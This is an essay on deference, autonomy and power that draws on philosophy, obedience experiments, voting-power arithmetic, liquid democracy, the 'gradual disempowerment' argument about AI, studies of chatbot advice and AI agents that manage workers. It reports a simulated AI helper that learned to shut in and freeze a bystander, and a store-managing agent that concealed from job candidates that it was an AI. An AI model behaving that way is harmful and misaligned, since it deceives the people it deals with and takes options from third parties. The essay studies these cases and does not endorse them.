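A client who defers about routes for a day still runs the rest of her life. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband about almost everything. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to whatever city his job takes them to, thinking her own friendships unimportant by comparison. He doesn't defer to her about other things in return. She hardly forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

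Hill thought she was servile because she failed to understand or value her own moral rights. Other philosophers have since disagreed about whether she governs herself, even if they all grant that she chose this life.

On Gerald Dworkin's account, a wife who habitually defers to her husband can still be autonomous. He thought autonomy was the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them in the light of one's deeper values. Wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army doesn't in itself make a person less autonomous. So if the wife asks herself whether she wants to be someone who defers, and finds that she does, her deference is her own. Dworkin added that manipulation must not have produced her endorsement. That is hard to establish in her case, because she takes all her opinions from her husband, including his opinion of her deference.

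Marina Oshana would probably say that the wife isn't autonomous, however carefully she reflected. In Oshana's view, an autonomous person has actual control over the important matters in her life, and other people's wishes don't settle them for her. The wife's choice to give up that control may have been autonomous, but that doesn't make her life afterwards autonomous, just as someone who freely joins a chain gang isn't free afterwards. Oshana would therefore need to know things that Hill doesn't describe, such as whether the wife has money of her own and what would happen if she refused to move.

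Oshana's account implies that a prisoner who keeps to her convictions isn't autonomous, though many people would call her a model of self-government. Oshana can reply that the jailers have taken away the prisoner's autonomy, which is part of what they did wrong, and that we admire the prisoner for her integrity rather than her autonomy.

Andrea Westlund judges the wife's autonomy by what the wife would do if someone challenged her. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund says she was never strongly tempted by the idea that self-government means rule by a "true" self. She connects autonomy with being answerable for the motives one acts on. Jackson (2018), in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, quotes her as saying that an autonomous person holds herself answerable "to external critical perspectives".

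Suppose a friend asks the wife why she gave up a job she loved to move again. If she can only say that her husband thinks it is best, and gives the same answer when asked why his opinion should settle it, she is deferring even about whether to defer. Westlund would say that she isn't autonomous. Another wife might answer that she cares more about a peaceful home than about any job, admit that the friend has a point about her pension, and think it over. She could defer as much as before and still be autonomous, even if her reasons didn't convince the friend. In her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), Westlund argued that extreme self-abnegation also damages a person's capacity for fully reciprocal relationships, because it undermines her disposition to answer to other people.

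Dworkin and Westlund both allow that a person can choose to defer to someone else and remain autonomous. For Dworkin, this depends on whether she endorses the deference on reflection, and for Westlund, on whether she will defend it when someone else objects. Oshana almost never allows it when the deference covers most of a person's life. All three could accept the climber's day on the rope, since she endorses it, can explain it, and directs her own life again in the evening.

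Oshana's account is the most useful for judging power, because control over one's circumstances is largely a matter of what one can bring about. Someone who says that the wife has lost nothing because she wholeheartedly chose her life is using a test like Dworkin's, which doesn't measure power. If she came to want a different life, her earlier endorsement wouldn't give her the money to rent a flat.

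### Acting on someone else's plan

If the guide tells the climber to walk down the slope and she walks, the walking is her own action, even though the decision was his. She knows what she is doing, does it on purpose, and chooses where to put each foot. If he instead hauls on the rope and she slides down, sliding isn't something she does.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that two people act together when, roughly, each intends that they do so, each adjusts to the other so that their plans fit together, and all of this is out in the open between them. That describes two friends on a climb quite well, but not a large organisation, where many people have no interest in the result. In *Massively Shared Agency* (2014), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argued that authority can make shared action possible among people who don't share the aim. Somebody designs a plan for the group, the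 members accept their parts or agree to let someone assign them, and they can find out as much of the plan as they need to.

If 200 people search a valley for a missing hiker, one might be the hiker's sister and another a soldier who was sent by his sergeant and doesn't want to be there. The soldier doesn't intend that the group find the hiker, so he is hard to fit into Bratman's account. In Shapiro's account, he takes part in the search as much as the sister does, provided he accepts the coordinator's instruction to cover the ground between the stream and the road. Walking that ground is his own action and also part of what the group does, although the coordinator decided where he should walk.

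The search shows how someone can keep their agency and still have much less power than the person directing them. The searchers and the coordinator have power-with, because nobody could search the whole valley alone before dark. But the coordinator can move any of the 200 searchers to another part of the valley, while the soldier can only withhold his own help.

How much of the result belongs to the directed person depends partly on what she knows. Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher of action, pointed out that someone can do a thing intentionally under one description and not under another. If the coordinator is secretly using the search to find a poacher, the soldier intentionally combs the riverbank, but he doesn't intentionally hunt anyone. By hiding the purpose, the coordinator has used the soldier for a project that isn't the soldier's own. *The Abnegated Self* deals with a more extreme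 loss, in which a person seems to transfer her agency to someone or something outside her. Ordinary obedience doesn't go that far, because the soldier can still choose to stop.

### How it feels to follow orders

Someone can perform an action and yet feel that it wasn't really hers. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Milgram thought losing one's sense of responsibility was the most far-reaching result of submitting to authority.

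In 2016 the psychologist Emilie Caspar and three colleagues tested how orders affect this sense in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) describes the task. Two participants could give each other real but mildly painful shocks in return for small sums of money. Sometimes they decided for themselves whether to give a shock, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do.

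The researchers in the 2016 study had participants judge the time between a key press and a tone that soon followed, rather than relying only on reports of how they felt. People tend to judge this gap as shorter when they press the key on purpose than when their finger moves involuntarily. Psychologists call this effect *temporal binding*, and many treat it as a sign of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Participants judged the gap to be longer under orders than when they chose freely, although they pressed the key themselves both times. A second experiment also found a weaker brain response to the outcome under orders.

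Later work by overlapping teams mostly agrees, with one exception. *Only giving orders?* also reports weaker binding under orders, even when the researchers changed the timing of the instructions. In the 2021 study, 25 people did the task in a brain scanner and 25 did it outside. Outside the scanner, participants shortened the gap by an average of 192 milliseconds when they chose freely and 176 under orders. In the scanner the figures were 73 and 74, so orders made no difference on average. People with more activity in one part of the frontal lobe kept a stronger sense of agency under orders, but this is a correlation in a small group.

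The scanned participants also rated how responsible they felt for the outcomes. Their average rating fell from 855 when they chose freely to 316 under orders, on a scale with arbitrary units, while their binding hardly changed. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* may help explain this by separating the *feeling* of agency, which may not reach consciousness, from the *judgement* of agency, which draws on what a person believes about the causes of an event. Someone in a firing squad knows that he pulled the trigger even if he doubts that his rifle held a real bullet. Participants under orders may have felt the keypress as theirs while judging that the experimenter was responsible for the shock.

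We can't infer from either measure how much power the participants had. Binding varies with things unrelated to control over the key. According to *It's Not My Fault*, it is weaker after people lose money than after neutral or good outcomes, and drugs that boost dopamine strengthen it in patients with Parkinson's disease. Caspar and colleagues note that it can occur even in people who only watch an action in a virtual environment.

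In the second experiment of *Only giving orders?*, commanders typed their instructions on a keyboard and then judged the time between their own keypress and the tone. Their judgements were no different when they decided about the shock than when they left the decision to the other person. Yet a commander whose orders people follow surely has more power over the shock when making that decision than when leaving it to someone else. If we used binding to measure power, we would miss that difference.

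A better test of power is what the participants could do. In the 2021 study, both keys worked on every trial, whatever the instruction was. Participants seldom pressed the key they had been told not to press, disobeying on average once or twice in 48 trials, but one pressed the opposite key throughout a block. Defying an experimenter is awkward, which makes disobeying harder. Still, participants had about as much control over whether the other person got a shock under orders as without them, even though they felt much less responsible for it. A conscript who will go to prison for refusing to fire has lost more power than they did, even if he feels that firing is entirely his own act.

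## What one person's agreement does to everyone else

Directing someone often affects people outside the pair. In the experiments by Caspar and colleagues, the shocks went to a third person. Sometimes outsiders gain, as a missing hiker does when 200 people let a coordinator tell them where to search. They can also lose, even when the director and the directed person both do well. When the hut warden started turning away climbers without guides, he was reacting to dozens of agreements, each of which may have suited the two people who made it.

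The four claims about direction are all about the directed person, so refuting them in the climber's case wouldn't show whether her agreement took an option away from anyone else. Nor would a loss to someone else show that the climber lost anything.

### Five votes and two promises

A climbing club has a committee of five, and three votes decide any question. Ines's vote matters only when the other four split evenly. Those four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are even splits, so she and every other member are each decisive in 6 cases out of 16. This fraction is each member's Banzhaf index.

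Now Tom and Ruth promise to vote however Ines tells them. She controls three votes and decides everything, so Tom and Ruth are never decisive any more. Olga and Paul agreed to nothing and still have a vote each, but they are never decisive either. Counting in sixteenths, Ines has gained 10 while Tom and Ruth have lost 12 between them, so the transfer claim fails here. It also leaves out the 12 that Olga and Paul have lost between them.

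Tom and Ruth seem to have made a poor bargain, because a different promise would have given them and Ines more power. The three could agree to hold a private vote beforehand and then all vote the way the majority of them chose. Each would sometimes have to vote against their own view, but each would be decisive whenever the other two disagreed, so in 8 cases out of 16 instead of 6. Olga and Paul would still have no power.

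For each person, there are 16 combinations of how the other four might want a vote to go. The table shows in how many of these combinations that person's own wish decides the result.

| Arrangement | Ines | Tom | Ruth | Olga | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes independently | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tom and Ruth vote as Ines says | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom takes his vote back | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
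| The three vote as their own majority decides | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If Tom can take his vote back before any meeting, his promise reduces his power by less than the second row shows. He can return to 4 by changing his mind, and to 6 if Ruth changes hers too. Olga and Paul can argue with Tom or offer him something, but they get their power back only if he or Ruth decides to leave Ines.

Any three members could always have combined against the other two, and Simpson would say this possibility already threatened everyone's freedom. But until Tom and Ruth made their promises, Olga and Paul could still expect to decide some votes.

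This doesn't mean that anyone wronged them. Committee members are allowed to have allies. Olga may not mind much either. If she nearly always wants what Ines wants, she will nearly always get it, though Barry and Dowding would call her lucky rather than powerful. The index doesn't reflect how often the two women agree, because it counts all 16 cases as equally likely.

### Delegated votes in the Pirate Party

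Germany's Pirate Party let thousands of its members give each other their votes on its online platform, LiquidFeedback. A member could vote directly or let another member vote on his behalf on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. The delegate could pass the votes she held to someone else. Members could take their votes back at any time, and all votes were public, though members used pseudonyms.

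*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013. The records cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

Most voters held only their own vote, while a few "super-voters" held many. Only 38 people ever voted with more than 100 delegations. Delegations became more unequal over time, and members became less likely to delegate to each other. Some members questioned whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

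Delegates' ability to decide votes grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes they held. The frequency with which they actually reversed the result that the other votes would have produced grew much more slowly, and on average they did so only about a third as often as they could have. Voters with many delegations also sided with the majority more often than ordinary users did. Removing all the delegated votes left 84.9 percent of the results unchanged.

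That last figure doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had voted in person, because it counts members who delegated as not voting. If they had voted themselves, they might not have voted as their delegates did. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegates on 61 percent of the proposals that both voted on, compared with 51 percent for two random voters.

Delegation could also help members who took no part in it, if they wanted proposals to pass. People who voted directly became more critical with experience. They approved about 80 percent of proposals at first and eventually less than half, while a proposal typically needed two thirds of the votes. Kling and colleagues think that without delegation the platform would have eventually passed hardly anything. Delegated votes kept approval at about 70 percent, perhaps because super-voters felt pressure not to defeat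 a proposal by themselves.

Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power wisely, and credit careful choice of delegates, public voting and the threat of recall, but they see no reason to assume this restraint will last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) comments that these findings don't contradict the idea that a balanced distribution of power would be desirable. This seems right, because people are still subject to a power that is used wisely, as a slave is to a kind master. Only the people who had delegated to a super-voter could take votes away, so the threat of recall protected outsiders only as far as those people cared about them.

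### Handing work over to AI

In the club, two promises were enough to leave Olga and Paul powerless. In a whole society, a single agreement usually makes so little difference to outsiders that nobody would think of refusing it for their sake, but millions of agreements might make a large difference. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues made an argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025. They contrast the process they describe with scenarios in which AI systems suddenly seize control. Their argument has six main steps:

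1. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they can't run without people's work and participation.
2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more and more of this work, including making decisions.
3. Each firm or government office gains by handing work over, and those that refuse fall behind.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
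5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. So people could permanently lose their hold on all three, although nobody intended it.

Suppose a town council gets most of its money from a tax on wages at ten factories. If one factory saves money by replacing its workers with AI systems, the council hardly notices. Once all ten have done so, the council relies on a tax on the factories' profits instead. Residents used to be able to threaten to strike or move away, but now the council would lose very little if they did. It might still treat them well, but it no longer has to. Some governments funded by oil revenue are in a similar position, because they don't depend on taxing their citizens.

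The fifth step is about how such losses spread. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour might also use AI to influence what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise and so to win back what they had lost.

Many of these handovers aren't direction, since a factory that replaces its workers has stopped giving them orders. But the structure is the same as in the committee, because the people who make each agreement gain from it and others lose some of their say. If power is variable-sum, an AI system can also gain power without anyone losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment. The third, fourth and fifth steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument are meant to make that connection.

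### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response, objects that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, which means roughly that it does what people want. People are often selfish and incompetent, so aligned AI might give us more effective control over what happens. For the same reason, Tom could do well to give Ines his vote if she is better than he is at getting what he wants.

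"What people want" doesn't specify which people. Companies and governments build and run most AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues think these organisations serve human interests less reliably than they seem to. A system that did exactly what a company wanted could still weaken the company's customers. If "aligned" meant serving what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the objection would probably succeed, but such a system would be much harder to build than one that follows its developer's intentions.

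The same response suggests that people could deal with the problems as they come up, perhaps with advice from AI systems. But good advice is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. An honest system might tell a citizen that her government needs sweeping reform, then refuse to help her bring it about because the government forbids such help. The response's rough guess is that scenarios of this kind are about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That might be true even if each step of the argument is plausible.

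According to a comment in another discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, corrigibility would solve the problem, at least in one sense of the word. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. This has the same limitation as Tom's right to take his vote back. If the factory owner can switch off his AI systems, he keeps his power over them, but the workers they replaced can't switch them off.

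In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster, with each change reinforcing the next and no meaningful opposition. Yet new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules about AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union may be better placed to cushion job losses, and China's government can control more tightly how AI spreads. He thinks the most serious disruption might even come from people reacting in advance to AI they expect.

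This is a good objection to the sixth step, which makes the loss permanent and global, but it is less effective against the fourth. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts well enough, a strike wouldn't threaten the studios. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance probably has the best chance of working early, while institutions still depend on the people resisting, so it matters a lot whether those people see the danger in time.

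It is hard to tell how far any of this has already happened. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asks for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI use don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If all programmers let AI write their code, they may be in charge of more software than before, or they may just be approving things they don't understand. The post suggests adding evidence such as interviews. The committee example is a reason to interview people outside these arrangements too, since Olga and Paul lost all their power without handing any over.

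### A helper that blocks the corridor

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used simulations to test whether an AI system that gives one person more options takes options away from another. Two simulated people, a user and a bystander, each try to reach a star in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. In some grids they have to touch a key first. The two aren't competing, since both can stand on the star at once and each gets a separate reward.

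An AI helper learned by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much her actions affect where she ends up. The helper didn't know either person's goal. The researchers estimated the user's empowerment by assuming she moved at random. They also trained helpers on three simpler measures of her options, such as how many squares she could reach.

| What the helper could do | What happened |
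|---|---|
| Push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into a corridor and shut the bystander in |
| Only push boxes next to it | It helped the user less, but cost the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without being on the grid itself | The bystander still lost empowerment |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four turns | It froze the bystander more often as training went on |

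The results were consistent for all four measures. In the first grid, the helper could have done just as much for the user by stepping aside without touching the box. In the last grid, the helper learned to freeze the bystander from trying to give the user more options, though nobody told it to. The user could have said truthfully that the helper had increased her power.

The researchers then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and stars. A helper trained on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the corridor, so the helper couldn't push the box there.

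Yang and colleagues also trained a helper to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this helper increased it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward was significantly lower than with a helper that served only her. They say that whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whose interests the helper should serve. Everyone's empowerment would also be difficult to work out with many bystanders.

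The figure of 106 out of 110 doesn't show how often helpers would disempower bystanders in real life. The researchers designed the original grid by hand, and all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. They trapped the user in a corner at the start to make the contrast as strong as possible. They say the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a corridor only one person can pass through at a time.

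Yang and colleagues give a condition under which a helper that closes bottlenecks will leave the bystander worse off overall. In simplified form, it compares that helper with another chosen as a standard. If the helper closes the corridor ten more times than the standard does, and the bystander loses 0.3 bits each time, the extra closures take away 3 bits. If everything else the helper does differently gives back at most 2 bits, the bystander is at least 1 bit worse off. The condition is close to common sense, but an inspector who knows it can look for passages that other people need and the helper can close.

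The simulated people also follow fixed rules for finding a path, and the bystander can't complain. But if a nurse's robot parks a trolley across the door of a hospital ward to give her more room, a patient can ask her to have it moved. Whether he gets out then depends on the nurse, much as Olga and Paul depend on Tom.

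## AI systems that direct people's choices

Some AI systems tell people what to do, unlike the helper in Yang and colleagues' simulations, which moved boxes but gave no instructions. They do this in at least three kinds of arrangement. A woman asks a chatbot how to answer her sister and sends whatever it writes. A delivery rider gets each job from an app that also records his rating. The staff of a shop in San Francisco get their tasks from an AI agent, a program that can carry out long projects with little supervision.

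The consequences of disobeying differ a lot among the three cases. The woman can ignore the chatbot without penalty, so it directs her only if she routinely follows its advice. The rider may get fewer orders or lose access to the app. The shop worker could lose her job, although the AI agent can't fire her without help from people.

### People who follow a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Some participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships, and three quarters of them later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up after two weeks, and the figure was still 60 percent for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

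*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversations. But people can become able to do more without feeling better, so this result doesn't show whether the participants gained or lost power.

A person can also follow one piece of advice without being under direction. A man who took GPT-4o's suggestion to see a dentist may have been planning to go anyway. The trial also relied on what people said they had done. People seem to be selective about the advice they accept. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice from AI when it was badly justified.

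### A week of conversations with Claude

A trial with one conversation can't show what happens when people keep coming back for instructions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower the user.

In *reality distortion*, the chatbot leaves a user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. In *value judgement distortion*, she lets it settle moral questions for her, such as whether she is a good person. In *action distortion*, she hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, such as what to say when she leaves her boyfriend. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, so they measured the "potential" for each kind of distortion.

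They also rated conversations for *authority projection*, which means treating the chatbot as an authority whose judgement ranks above one's own. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the researchers looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
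| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, the most common topic. Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for the personal topics, including about 9.5 percent for relationships.

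Another version of Claude did the rating. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a rather loose standard on a four-level scale, where one level separates moderate from severe. The rates are therefore better for comparing topics than for estimating how many people were harmed.

The researchers found signs that the user had acted on a reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and on an action distortion in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot.

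### Calling a chatbot "Master"

The users who projected authority most strongly asked Claude's permission for everyday decisions, called it "Master", "daddy" or "guru", and told it that it knew better than they did. In 539 conversations examined more closely, users most often gave Claude the milder role of expert or mentor. Sharma and colleagues found that users who projected more authority onto Claude were more likely to show signs of having acted on a distortion.

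The titles a user gives a chatbot don't reliably show how obedient she is. Some of these conversations were role play, and the rating system accidentally included some in which the user was the master and Claude the servant. A user who never gives the chatbot a title may still do whatever it recommends.

Among more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year. It increased sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10 percent. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase took several months. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The data can't separate these explanations.

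Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. Ratings were below average when someone appeared to have acted against her values or judgement, which is unsurprising because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A thumbs up is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good for the user, and training a chatbot to earn as many as possible might make the problem worse.

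The researchers tested part of this worry with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that companies use in training. On 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, selecting answers by the model's scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So ordinary training may not strongly encourage such answers, but it doesn't reliably discourage them either.

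Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, gave Anthropic as their affiliation, so the company was partly studying its own product. The team published its prompts so that others can study other chatbots. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over time or tell whether Claude had caused anything that happened in that person's life.

### Why deference isn't disempowerment

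Anthropic comments that the users kept asking Claude what to do and Claude told them, so they weren't passive victims of manipulation. A critic might call this finding convenient for Anthropic. Even if it is right, it shows only that people agreed to the direction, not whether they lost anything by it.

Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowerment in itself. By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let another person take charge. If a woman who hates paperwork lets a chatbot choose her electricity supplier, and it picks the cheap green tariff she would have wanted, she isn't disempowered in any of these three ways.

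They treat lost skills the same way. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver hasn't become disempowered in their sense, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on her values.

This definition is closer to autonomy than to power, since it would count a prisoner who keeps to her convictions as empowered. It would also count a woman as disempowered if she sent a message written for her that misrepresented her, even though she could have written her own, as Sharma and colleagues point out about a similar case. Their results therefore don't measure how often chatbots reduce people's options.

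The measurement is also in some tension with the definition. A conversation is rated severe for action distortion potential when the user hands over many decisions and actions across her life, so the rate of 1 in 6,000 is roughly a rate of heavy deference. Some of those users may have received advice that suited them very well. The researchers compare such deference with seeing a doctor, who could also mislead a patient about her health, but whose training and professional ethics make that less likely.

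### What people can still do without AI

Someone who relies on a chatbot could still lose power, as the client did when she forgot her own way to the lakes. Several recent studies have tested people's skills after AI help, but the AI in these studies assisted people without directing them, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effects of direction.

Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021 to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* describes 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points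 for this fall. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else that changed during those months may explain the fall. The researchers stressed this limit, according to Scimex.

Randomised trials are better at isolating the effect of AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those students did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but then 17 percent worse on an exam taken without help. A version of the AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

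Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a smaller trial for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster either. Those who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who just let it write the code.

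Two studies that did not randomly assign AI use had broadly similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, though the people who asked may have found the puzzles harder to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement in most of them, but not among those with links to elite contests. That group may have used AI in addition to practising, while the others may have used it instead of practising.

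A doctor who finds more adenomas with AI and fewer without it has gained power when the system works and lost some when it doesn't. People who follow instructions without thinking could plausibly lose more skill than these doctors and programmers did, because they get even less practice at judging for themselves. None of these studies tested this.

### Apps that manage workers

Companies that find work for people through apps often use *algorithmic management*, in which software assigns, monitors and rates the work. The European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU do platform work of this kind. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a November 2026 report by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which more than 40 percent of platform workers described invasive surveillance, little autonomy and apps that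 turned their tasks into a kind of game.

Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that some workers it interviewed around the world had accepted unsafe jobs because of ratings, bonuses and other pressures from the app. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. Low pay and the lack of other work probably explain much of these couriers' lack of power. A human dispatcher with the same power over their income might have treated them no better, and neither the interviews nor the survey compares apps with human dispatchers.

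The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires national law to presume that a person is a platform's employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform then has to prove otherwise, and that actual practice counts for more than the terms of the contract. So the Directive treats direction as a reason to give the worker the protections that other employees have, including a minimum wage and sick pay, rather than as a wrong.

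The Directive also restricts how platforms direct people. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them. They may not track off-duty workers, try to predict who will join a union, or let an algorithm fire anyone. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, workers get the right to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. A rider with these rights still goes where the app sends him, but he can contest being locked out of it.

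Most riders don't have these rights yet. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and Europinione reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that treat platform workers as employees. Germany and seven other countries hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch. The Commission can take late governments to court, but workers generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law.

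### AI agents that hire people

Luna, an AI agent that runs on a Claude model, manages a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the startup Andon Labs signed the lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, and told it to run the business. Luna found contractors online, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. It sends the staff instructions on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

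Luna didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI. It told someone at Andon Labs that doing so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Candidates might well want to know this before agreeing to take orders from Luna, so their agreement is less informed than it looks, even if Luna described the hours and pay accurately.

In August 2026 one of the workers lost their job. *Time* ran the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), but the details make Luna seem less powerful than the headline does. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to find the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed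 the recommendation and carried it out. The lab is also the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay.

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm with another agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When Mona suggested that the staff cook them in a high-speed oven, they pointed out that the eggs would explode. The staff evidently still used their own judgement while working for an AI manager.

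Other agents hire people for single errands. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* says that the website RentAHuman has more than 11,000 job ads, and that one agent helping with a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* says the site is probably a gimmick, and Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* says that people, rather than agents, often seem to be setting up the tasks. A fixed-fee errand also involves rather little direction, since it is closer to Simon's sales contract than to the employment contract of Luna's staff.

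### Whose power it is

The dismissal at the shop raises the question of whether Luna had power over the worker or only Andon Labs did. The philosopher Seth Lazar has written mostly about the power that people and companies exercise through algorithms. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, he calls part of it "intermediary power", which a platform has because people deal with one another through it. A delivery app stands between the rider, the restaurant and the customer, so whoever designs it can change what each of them can do without giving anyone instructions.

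Lazar thinks we should ask what such power is for, how its holders use it and whether they are the right people to have it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, he argues that power holders must also be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them, to the community those decisions affect. Andon Labs could show why the worker lost the job, because it had the conversation logs. A company that can't explain why its app locked a rider out fails Lazar's requirement, even if the decision was fair.

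Some republicans also examine the role of the people behind the system. James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad, in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, argue that algorithms can help a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. Jonne Maas, in *Machine learning and power relations*, similarly argues that the people who build and deploy these systems can dominate those who depend on the systems, because the builders and deployers aren't accountable enough. On these views, a worker should direct her complaint at the company.

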